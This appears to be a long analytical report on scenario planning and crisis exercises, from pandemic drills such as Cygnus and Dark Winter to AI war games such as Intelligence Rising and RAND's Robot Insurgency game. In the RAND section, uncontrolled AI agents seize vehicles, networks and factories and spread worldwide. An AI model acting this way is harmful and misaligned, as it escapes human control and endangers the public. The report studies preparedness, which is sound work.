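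Adding an event to a scenario makes it less probable, but can make it feel more probable, because each event has a cause and the reader can picture the sequence. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who wrote in 1973 that people use the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind as a clue to how likely an event is. The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. For example, someone might think "a rival's accident leads the government to halt training runs" is more likely than "the government halts training runs", although the second statement covers every case in the first as well as halts with other causes.

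This also means that an ending can be likely even if one story that leads to it is not. The government might halt training runs after a cyberattack, an election or a treaty, so the chance of a halt could be well above 26 per cent. To estimate the chance of a halt, planners have to consider the other events that could lead to one.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a related problem in scenario exercises with political experts. When the experts divided broad possibilities into more specific futures, they raised their probabilities so much that the totals for mutually exclusive futures exceeded 100 per cent. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more prone to this error than those who relied on one big theory. Tetlock's results suggest that the open-minded participants whom organisers of scenario exercises usually want may be the most likely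 to make it.

Suppose an official in an AI scenario exercise thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI progress levels off by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance that it continues. The organisers give her three detailed stories in which it continues, and she rates them at 30, 30 and 25 per cent. Those ratings add up to 85 per cent instead of 60, so her total is now 125. If she scales all her estimates down to total 100, the chance she gives to progress levelling off falls from 40 to 32 per cent because the organisers described continued progress in more detail, even though she has learned no new facts.

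Schoemaker thought this weakness could be useful. He suggested that scenarios work because the conjunction fallacy makes neglected futures seem more likely, which counteracts overconfidence. This could help a manager who had given a real danger almost no chance. But it would lead someone who had already estimated the danger correctly to overestimate it, and the organisers may not know which participants had underestimated it.

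Researchers disagree about whether this is how scenarios work. Derbyshire and three co-authors wrote in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that their own experiment had not reproduced the effect and that Phadnis and colleagues had not found it either. Schoemaker accused them of making a false claim about the earlier study. In their reply to him and other critics, they stood by their wording but agreed that his 1993 paper had not tested the idea directly. The study by Phadnis and colleagues is weak evidence against the effect, because they asked experts what to invest in and how confident they were, not how likely each scenario was.

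### "Surprising" futures and "plausible" ones

Planners commonly ask for outcomes that are extreme but plausible. They avoid the word "probable" because they think it keeps people too close to the past. In a newer randomised experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the choice of word makes a difference.

Researchers recruited 264 people online, all with a degree or an equivalent qualification, and gave them diagrams of the forces that affect British house prices and deaths from COVID-19. Participants saw a recent figure for each and then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. Some had to give "surprising" values, some "plausible" ones and some "probable" ones.

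The word "surprising" produced wider ranges for both house prices and COVID-19 deaths. For house prices, with the simpler of two diagrams, the average gap between the high and low values was about £174,000 for "surprising", £100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000 for "probable". The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for COVID-19 deaths. This suggests that planners who ask for plausible extremes may get ranges only slightly wider than if they asked for probable ones.

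The COVID-19 result is less convincing. With the simpler diagram, the average range for "surprising" was about ten times the range for "plausible", but the answers varied so much that a few very large ones may have inflated the average. With the more complex diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one.

The experiment measured the width of the ranges but not their accuracy. It also tested only one step of an eight-stage method, on individuals who spent about 20 minutes on the task without the group discussion of a real exercise. Still, changing one word is easy to try in an AI exercise. Organisers could ask half the participants for plausible developments and half for surprising ones, then check whether the second list adds anything useful.

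### Large changes in how people describe themselves

*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) reports some of the largest effects in this research. The subtitle mentions four companies, but the article describes 170 participants from ten organisations. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that people were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared. The comparison group was 44 people who had not taken part in the scenario workshops and were willing to fill in the survey twice.

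Survey respondents rate how much they agree with 25 statements about how they make decisions, and receive a score from 1 to 5 for each of five styles. The "dependent" style means seeking advice from others, and the "spontaneous" style means deciding quickly.

| Style | Workshop group, before | Workshop group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
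| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

Researchers often express such changes as an effect size, *d*, which is the change divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 counts as large. The changes in the workshop group ranged from 0.73 to 1.51.

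Effects this large are suspicious because the survey is meant to measure people's habitual way of making decisions, which a few workshops are unlikely to transform. Participants also described themselves at the end of a programme that had encouraged them to think more imaginatively and work together. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given the answers they thought desirable.

The comparison group was also quite different from the start. Its members scored much lower on the rational style, and 18 of the 44 had been with their organisation for more than ten years, compared with 11 of the 87 workshop participants who gave personal details.

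The changes may not all have been good. Bodin and colleagues welcome the move from rational to intuitive decisions as a sign of creativity, but the rational score is based partly on statements about planning important decisions carefully and checking facts. If an AI developer's directors actually did less of this after an exercise, it would be a concern for the company.

The fall in avoidance is more encouraging, because a badly designed exercise might increase avoidance, according to Janis and Mann's model. However, the survey asked people directly whether they put off important decisions. Defensive avoidance is unconscious in their model, so managers like those at Beta Co might sincerely report that they were avoiding nothing.

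### Do companies that plan with scenarios perform better?

Statistical studies of whole companies are meant to test whether scenario planning improves outcomes, which is the effect that matters most. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) studied two British industries and linked scenario use to higher profits and faster growth, but stronger companies may be more likely to plan this way.

A third factor, such as a longer planning horizon, could also explain both scenario use and company success. A survey by Linneman and Klein, cited by Phadnis and colleagues, found that 38 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies used scenarios by 1981, and that companies with longer planning horizons used them more. If thinking further ahead helps a company make money, companies that use scenarios will look more successful even if the scenarios contribute nothing.

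Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) dealt with part of this problem by measuring foresight and performance at different times. They assessed how well large companies' foresight practices matched their needs in 2008, and compared this with their performance in 2015. The best-prepared companies were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200 per cent more.

The study compares foresight practices in 2008 with profits in 2015, so the profits cannot have caused the practices. But a company with capable managers and plenty of money in 2008 would probably have had good foresight practices then and good results later. "Foresight" also covers much more than scenarios, including watching for new technologies and competitors. The study therefore does not show that hiring a scenario team would increase a company's profitability by 33 per cent.

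A more convincing study would compare companies that had similar profits, management and planning horizons before some of them began to use scenarios. It would also identify a decision that the scenarios changed and show how that decision affected the company's results. Without that link, a company can learn little about what to do from even a strong correlation.

### What experiments could still find out

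*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* distinguishes random assignment from random sampling, which people often confuse. Researchers randomly assign participants to receive the scenarios or not, so that they can attribute a difference between the groups to the scenarios. They use random sampling to choose who enters the study, so that the result applies to a wider population. The article concludes that no experiment on scenario planning has achieved both, and that one probably could not, because executives in the same company would talk to one another and the comparison group would soon hear about the scenarios.

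Derbyshire and his co-authors therefore want experiments alongside case studies. They cite research on strategic inertia by Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), who first used archives to study companies that kept to a successful strategy after their industry had changed. The researchers then gave two randomly assigned groups the same business task, but told one that the company had done well in the past and the other that it had done badly. The experiment confirmed that past success was one of the reasons people were slower to see the need for change, a pattern already found in the archives of real companies.

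Experiments become impractical when researchers test together all the conditions that might make an exercise work. The company cases suggested seven such conditions. If each is either present or absent, there are 128 combinations, and testing just ten companies in each would take 1,280. In their reply to critics, Derbyshire and his co-authors agree that the effort grows rapidly once an experiment accounts for differences between organisations. Researchers will have to test one or two conditions at a time, such as whether participants see a workable alternative along with the danger.

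The article also recommends studying individuals rather than companies, because people have to change their minds before a company changes its strategy. This is reasonable for testing Wack's theory. But at Alpha-a, nearly every director thought the expansion was very risky, and the chief executive still did not change position. An experiment that measured the directors' average opinion would have missed the chief executive's resistance, which mattered most.

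The best design the article proposes is an experiment inside a real company's scenario exercise, which researchers then repeat at several other companies. A large AI developer or a government department could start by randomly assigning its own teams to go through an exercise in either March or June, then asking all of them in May how they would handle the same decision. The June teams would provide the comparison that the transport studies lacked, as long as the March teams didn't tell them about the scenarios before they answered in May.

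## What governments did after exercises on pandemics and other subjects

Nobody seems to have worked out how often governments act after an exercise, and experiments on people's judgment cannot show it. The European Environment Agency said there was little guidance on how to get scenarios used because there was too little research.

The best-documented cases are British, because the public inquiry into Covid-19 obtained internal papers about earlier exercises and questioned the ministers and officials responsible. These cases are not a typical sample, because inquiries follow disasters, and an exercise that helped prevent one is unlikely to be examined so closely.

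### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, describes four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis centre. The exercise was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, local emergency forums and prisons.

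The exercise's main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The organisers also drew up 22 detailed lessons. One concerned how much support hospitals would need from the social care system if they carried out plans to move patients there to free beds. Officials also tended to rely on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the written plans.

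Ministers seemed to take the subject seriously. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a sub-committee of the National Security Council that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month at the sub-committee's request. These were good conditions for follow-up compared with the company cases, because people with authority cared about the problem and gave the work to a dedicated group.

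But nobody at the February meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. Timing may be part of the reason, because the foreword to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) is dated July, five months after ministers met. The board's work plan then left out three things the ministers had just agreed to consider.

| Task | Position when Covid-19 arrived in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Draft emergency legislation | Complete |
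| Plans for managing excess deaths | Partly complete |
| Plans to expand health and social care quickly | Incomplete |
| Review of the 2011 flu pandemic strategy | Incomplete |
| Consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home | Never in the board's work plan |
| Plan for pandemics with different characteristics | Never in the board's work plan |
| Consider more radical ways to control transmission | Never in the board's work plan |

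The missing tasks were closely related to the decisions that ministers had to make in a hurry in early 2020.

In June 2020 officials checked all 22 lessons and found that the government had fully addressed eight, partly addressed six and was still working on the other eight, according to an analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The pandemic was five months old by then, so the number completed before it arrived may have been lower. By its own count, Scotland had eight recommendations incomplete when Covid-19 arrived.

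The UK government's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* gives a more flattering account, saying that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and had "taken forward" actions on each. Both accounts can be true, since an action has been "taken forward" once a department starts work on it. The number of completed actions is therefore a better measure of uptake than the number accepted.

### Why the work stopped

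Officials' main explanation was Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential activities. The flu board did not meet for a year. Related work in Scotland and Northern Ireland also stopped, while Wales appears to have waited for the UK government to update the 2011 strategy.

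The delays began before Yellowhammer. In August 2017 the head of the secretariat, Katharine Hammond, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources to the programme. The board then missed its original deadline of early 2018. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the work would have been late even without Yellowhammer.

Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Witnesses also said it had increased stocks of critical medicines. So the diverted effort helped pandemic preparation somewhat, though it did not advance the surge plans that Cygnus had called for.

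Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had felt "reassured that essentially everything was in hand" because the board existed. By then the ministerial sub-committee the board reported to had not met for more than a year. A follow-up board can do harm if a new minister takes its existence as proof that the work is getting done, and a list of unfinished actions would have been more useful to Hancock.

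Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice what the government did after the Cygnus exercise. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020.

### How far a flu exercise prepares a country for another disease

Some of the Cygnus lessons, such as the need for more hospital and social care capacity, would apply to almost any severe pandemic. But because the exercise started in the seventh week of its fictional pandemic, players could not practise stopping the virus early. The 2011 strategy had assumed that nobody could keep a new flu virus out of the country or contain it there, so the exercise left the strategy's central assumption untested. Similarly, an AI exercise that begins after a dangerous model has spread could not test whether the spread was preventable.

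People in government had thought the strategy would also work for other respiratory diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that flu had "proved an imperfect model for Covid-19".

Eight months before Cygnus, officials had held an exercise on a disease more like Covid-19. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, concerned MERS, a deadly illness caused by another coronavirus. The scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled MERS in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned these actions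 to anyone. Officials completed some in part, but they did not complete the briefing paper or the planning for quarantine.

Nobody in the health department or its public health agency combined the scale of Cygnus, which matched that of Covid-19, with the more relevant disease in Alice to ask how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Britain had therefore never practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) examines the results. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but Britain had no widespread system of testing, tracing or isolation for several months.

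More exercises might not have closed this gap. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 during the SARS epidemic, had already drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine and health checks at the border. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS. South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories in response to a real outbreak of MERS, and it could quickly detect and isolate Covid-19 cases in January 2020.

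In autumn 2025, nine years after Cygnus, Britain held a national exercise called Pegasus about a new enterovirus. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The government said in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that it expects the lessons to apply to a range of diseases. It had also hoped that the flu strategy would work for other diseases, but it has better grounds this time because players worked through the disease's emergence and containment as well as its later spread. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) also commits all four nations to prepare for five routes of transmission, including touch and insect bites.

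The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) draws on early findings from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 flu strategy, which the follow-up to Cygnus was supposed to review. Ministers had promised the new strategy in their response to the Inquiry. The Inquiry and a pandemic that killed more than 200,000 people in Britain therefore did more to bring about the new strategy than either exercise.

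### Dark Winter and smallpox vaccination

In the United States, a large government programme did follow an exercise. On 22 and 23 June 2001, 12 current or former senior government or military officials played members of the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* describes three mock meetings set over a fortnight. *Shining Light Dark Winter* explains that, where they could, the organisers let the players' decisions affect what happened next, which makes the exercise a crisis game.

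In a simulated smallpox attack, terrorists released the virus in three shopping malls. By the thirteenth day of the simulation, there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the country was running out of vaccine, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). About eighteen months after the exercise, President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate Americans against smallpox.

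The terrorist attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn could easily explain why the government took biological attack more seriously. Dark Winter may also have contributed, because it exposed the vaccine shortage and the White House heard about it. Vice President Dick Cheney, whose office received a briefing on the game, became a leading advocate of vaccination.

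The best time to look for the game's own influence is the eleven weeks between the exercise and 11 September. By 14 August, former senator Sam Nunn had told a House hearing how, in the game, the national stockpile of 12 million vaccine doses ran out in 12 days, according to the web article *Terrorism* (Cole 2001). But the vaccination plan came only after the real attacks.

Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, called the briefing dramatic but added that "we were well on this road already". Scahill's *Germ Boys and Yes Men* quotes this remark from the *Washington Post*. Libby had some reason to play down outside influence on his office, but his account fits the order of events.

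The game did not point to a single policy either. Jerome Hauer, a public health official who had taken part in it, disagreed with Cheney's office and argued that vaccinating the whole country would be riskier than the threat. A vaccine shortage is a good reason to buy more vaccine, but officials would still have to decide whether to vaccinate healthy people before an attack.

The vaccination programme soon stalled. *The Nation*'s *A Pox on America* describes a plan to vaccinate half a million hospital emergency workers first, then 10 million other emergency staff, and finally any member of the public who wanted the vaccine. The government had meant to finish the first phase by late February 2003. By 28 March, health workers had given only 29,584 doses, about 6 per cent of the target, and at least ten health departments had suspended vaccination after news of deaths. *The Nation*, which also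 first ran Scahill's article, was hostile to the Bush administration, but its politics are unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

Dark Winter probably contributed to the decision by giving officials a detailed smallpox scenario shortly before they became receptive to it. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the programme would not have existed without the exercise.

In a British exercise in March 2015, hospitals tested how they would cope with several Ebola patients at once. Shortly afterwards, the health service created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, including four centres with eight beds in total for airborne ones. But the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had already brought cases to Britain, so here too the exercise may not have been the reason for the change. Both governments acted once events had made the danger hard to ignore. Shell's planners had predicted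 much the same after briefing governments about oil.

### The Coast Guard's repeated scenarios

The US Coast Guard began a scenario programme called Long View in 1998 and renamed it Evergreen in 2003, according to CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank. The Coast Guard runs a new round about every four years. J. Peter Scoblic, a researcher who studied the programme in detail, uses it to challenge the usual explanation of short-term thinking in government.

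In that explanation, the cause is incentives, such as the two-year terms of U.S. House members. Scoblic argues in *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* that officials also focus on the present because they don't know how to handle the uncertainty of the distant future. If he is right, longer terms would not be enough, because officials would still need a method for thinking about that uncertainty.

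Scoblic found that Long View and Evergreen gave people in the Coast Guard such a method, and that these people paid more attention to the long term despite constant operational demands. Cherryflava's *How thinking long-term can improve how you manage in the short-term* reproduces passages in which a former vice admiral values the "structured way" of addressing uncertainties and a former executive calls the change an "inflection point" for the organisation. This evidence is about beliefs and habits, and it comes from insiders' recollections.

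Evergreen's clearest link to personnel is training. The programme's manager told The Business of Government that it aims to develop a "foresight mindset" in the workforce. He also wanted to connect future challenges to gaps in the Coast Guard's capabilities, and those gaps to its budget. Kelley and Schulman (2023) report in *Coast Guard completes Evergreen V strategic foresight report* that the fifth round alone took four years of workshops, games and research involving more than 300 people. Many of them presumably took what they had learned back to their ordinary jobs.

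Evidence of changed decisions is thinner. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) credits the programme with a greater emphasis on preparing for Arctic missions in 2005, after scenario work suggested that melting ice would open new sea routes to competition. The claim is specific and plausible, but the ice was already retreating, and the Coast Guard might have shifted its attention to the Arctic anyway. A budget request from that time citing the scenarios would be much stronger evidence.

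CNAS also quotes a less favourable finding from 2020, when Evergreen was 22 years old. A RAND research centre that works for the Department of Homeland Security concluded that the Coast Guard's strategy-making and planning "generally lack obvious connections" to systematic foresight. The centre was hardly hostile to the programme, since it later drafted the final report of Evergreen's fifth round.

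Scoblic and RAND may both be right, because he studied how people think and RAND studied how the service makes its plans. Officers can use an idea from a workshop in a decision years later without mentioning its source. This makes it hard to prove that the programme didn't influence a decision.

### Obstacles that recur

The European Environment Agency's review found that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy. Their information may be irrelevant to policymakers, they may lack support from the people who matter, or planners may ignore how the institution works.

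Short political terms are the most familiar obstacle to acting on an exercise. A minister who funds pandemic preparations spends the money now, but a successor will probably get the benefit. First Branch Forecast's *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020), which draws on a survey of American agencies, reports that a change of leader can also end support for the exercises themselves. Some agencies try to protect the work by giving it to career staff. At the CIA, long-serving employees with close ties to senior leaders run it, and FEMA has made senior career executives "Priority Champions".

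Someone also needs to be responsible for each recommendation. Public Health England's report on Cygnus suggests that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons and assess whether further action is appropriate. That wording lets an organisation take no action without visibly failing to do what was asked. The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, an action plan that specifies who will do what.

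The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, about a year after the last of the exercise's three main days. The government could justify the wait by pointing to a further phase of the exercise, on recovery, that it had planned for 2026. It has also been reluctant to let an outside body check its progress. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) describes how ministers avoided creating the independent body for emergency preparedness that the Inquiry's chair most wanted.

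When exercises are detached from budgets, nobody has the money to act on their lessons. Hammond complained about resources in 2017, and the British Treasury planned only for financial and economic emergencies in which it took the lead. Many American agencies wanted a central hub for foresight, possibly in the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. Putting it there could bring exercises closer to spending decisions. But a hub can also become a bottleneck. Britain had a central team for emergency planning, and when preparations for a no-deal Brexit overwhelmed it, pandemic work stopped across several departments.

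Staff turnover makes this worse. Cygnus players who remembered swine flu could partly make up for not knowing the plans, but people who joined later would have had neither that experience nor the habit of consulting the plans. The Inquiry has called for a single online archive of exercise reports and action plans, which would make old lessons easier to find, though staff would still need a reason to look for them.

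### One exercise or many

A second exercise can test whether governments fixed the problems found in the first, but repeating exercises does not ensure that they do. Between 2003 and 2016, British exercises repeatedly identified weaknesses in testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and the capacity to treat a surge of patients. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports instead of acting on the lessons, and that the reports had become "an end in themselves".

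The Coast Guard differs from Britain mainly in having kept one programme, Evergreen, running for more than 25 years. *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025) reports new work on topics including Antarctica and seabed security. Britain held separate exercises on SARS, Ebola, MERS and flu, and did not connect their lessons. Continuity probably helps, but the two records are hard to compare because a public inquiry checked Britain's exercises against a list of promised actions, while the favourable evidence about the Coast Guard comes largely from its own people. A similar check of Evergreen's recommendations might also find many of them unfinished.

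The Inquiry accepts that large exercises are costly and can distract ministers from urgent business, but recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. On that schedule, the next exercise after Cygnus would have taken place by October 2019, when the flu board had not met for almost a year. That would have been too late to build laboratories before Covid-19 arrived, but ministers could have discovered that most of the work they had asked for in 2017 was unfinished.

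## AI crisis games: what players decide and what they learn

The designers of Exercise Cygnus could draw on the history of real flu pandemics. Designers of AI crisis games have far less history, so they have to decide for themselves how fast AI improves, whether anyone can control it and what a government could do about it. These decisions affect how the games end. If repeated sessions turn into a race, that may reflect how people behave under pressure, or it may only reflect the rules.

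### How a session runs

In *Intelligence Rising*, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, anything from offering AI researchers visas to blockading Taiwan, and divides its research effort among AI technologies. The teams choose their moves at the same time and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice, and describes how the world has changed.

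The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. A game lasts four to five hours on average.

RAND's "Day After AGI" games take two hours and need no preparation. Between 10 and 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. They then learn of a new development, which usually makes the crisis worse, and discuss it again. RAND writes both stages of the crisis in advance, so players never find out whether their first recommendations would have helped.

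The AI Futures Project, a research group, bases its game on its own scenario, AI 2027. Players take the roles of people and institutions in the story. One player plays the AI and decides how it behaves, whereas in *Intelligence Rising* the safety of the most advanced AI depends partly on dice rolls.

### Racing and fragile agreements in *Intelligence Rising*

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) looks back on 43 games run from September 2020 to July 2024. Three of its four authors had helped design the game and were its lead facilitators. The fourth, Alexander Saeri, had not run any of the games and led the questioning. He and the facilitators settled on three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own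 views. The facilitators answered separately, then worked together to sort their answers into groups.

The facilitators had completed forms after only 17 of the 43 games, and Saeri gave them these forms to help them remember. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from memory, in some cases of games played nearly four years earlier, so words such as "often" and "usually" in the findings are impressions rather than counts.

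The facilitators recalled that companies raced each other in almost every game where research was public. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments that AI safety mattered, but tended to neglect it in their own research until the end. Teams stole research from each other in most games, and a successful theft late in a game could change who was winning. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. A few games ended with players using nuclear weapons.

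Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them. Teams that began negotiating only when the technology was nearly ready seldom found terms that satisfied both countries. The games that went well tended to involve early cooperation between states, or a pause before anyone had built AGI.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. This result is striking because many of the players already took the risks seriously. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many participants work on AI risk.

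However, teams often completed the technology on the game's last turn, when waiting would have meant giving up their chance to win. A real company could deploy its system a few months later. A fairer test would give players a reason to care about what happens next, for example by continuing the game for two more turns without telling them when it will end.

### Which results came from the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant rule beside each recurring pattern to help readers judge their findings. The table uses that list to separate what the designers and facilitators supplied from what the players decided.

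| Recurring pattern | What the rules or facilitator supplied | What players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Governments respond to AI too late | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | Government teams mostly dealt with problems that had already appeared |
| Elections distract the United States | An election every two turns, settled by dice and events in the game | Some teams used their actions to help win the next election |
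| Parties break agreements | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply | At least one party usually chose to defect |
| The United States finds it hard to nationalise AI companies | The team must pass extra checks that represent Congress or the courts | Whether to try |
| The side that is behind attacks | Teams can build up military and cyber power and use it | Whether to attack, and when |
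| Chip shortages slow AI progress without stopping it | The facilitator decides how much research capacity a team loses | Whether to disrupt the supply |

The last row is hardly a finding, because the facilitator decides how much a chip shortage matters. The facilitators may be right, but the players' behaviour adds no evidence. The broken agreements are more informative because each team had a real choice. However, secretly asking a team whether it wants to cheat reminds it that it can, so teams might break fewer agreements if the facilitator never asked.

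The players' backgrounds also affected the results. Facilitators noticed over time that players on the Chinese team tended to take AI safety seriously and behave more consistently than those playing the American government. But most players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The pattern therefore mostly reflects the way well-educated Westerners interested in AI risk imagine the Chinese government. American players even had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

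Few of the players had held the jobs they were acting out. Apart from the conference games, 38 games were for existing groups. Of these, 22 were for students, trainees or academics, seven were at think tanks or other non-profits, four at AI companies and two at insurers. The remaining three are listed as "other" and could include a government group, since the breakdown has no category for governments.

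Facilitators also had to use their own judgment, and they sometimes ruled differently on questions such as whether a government could nationalise a company. They shared lessons between games, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge makes the three facilitators' reflections less independent. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusions separately.

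The best check would be for other teams to design their own games about the same rivalry, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend. RAND has begun to do this. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about national leaders who try to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces a newer game, *Breakwater*, about whether a country would use cyberattacks or military force to hold back a rival's AI. If players in *Breakwater* also attack the leader, the pattern in *Intelligence Rising* is less likely to be a product of that game's rules. RAND calls its results from early sessions "initial observations and hypotheses".

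### A robot insurgency from briefing to recommendations

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of RAND's games in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. RAND ran the game four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

The players act as the president's advisers after a huge cyberattack on the United States. Attackers have taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

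Players in all four runs tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the possible culprits called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they thought the attack was an act of war and the United States should move quickly to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, the United States and China would need to shut down networks together very quickly. A president would find it hard to ask Beijing for that kind of help just after sending the navy towards Taiwan.

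Some players therefore looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. Finding them in the first half of a two-hour session is a good result.

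The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The players now wanted to fight back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Players in one run realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that the government would need to organise any response. In two runs, some players wanted citizens to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed in order to recover.

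At the end, the facilitator asked players to reconsider their first recommendations. In some of RAND's sessions, players also work backwards from the crisis to decide what someone could have done to prevent it. RAND's analysts then used the notes to identify seven key issues, seven main capabilities the government might need, and five "playbooks", or plans to prepare in advance. The capabilities and plans included rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI models, a way to shut down selected machines, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

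The scenario made some of these requests almost inevitable. Smith and colleagues identify attribution as a central need, but the first turn asks players how to respond to an attack without telling them who was responsible. Similarly, the AI's silence in the second turn prompted players to ask for a better understanding of AI motives. The players' reasoning about China is a more useful result, because the scenario did not require them to notice that the best response to one culprit would ruin the response to another.

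RAND plans to run the game again and give some players the capabilities that earlier players wanted, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. This would test whether those capabilities help much better than asking a fifth group what it lacks. If players who know the attacker's identity still cannot agree on a response, faster attribution may be less useful than the first four groups believed.

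### How many games RAND has run

The 52 runs Girven reported covered nine scenarios and totaled 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players in a typical two-hour session. RAND has since published reports on more games.

Three reports each cover one scenario: *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers a larger set of games. RAND has also combined the results of five scenarios, including *Cyber Surprise*, and, separately, the results of games set or held in Europe.

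| Scenario or group of games | Crisis | Games | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two Moonshots* | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme, then an American company says it has reached AGI | 6 | Published October 2025 |
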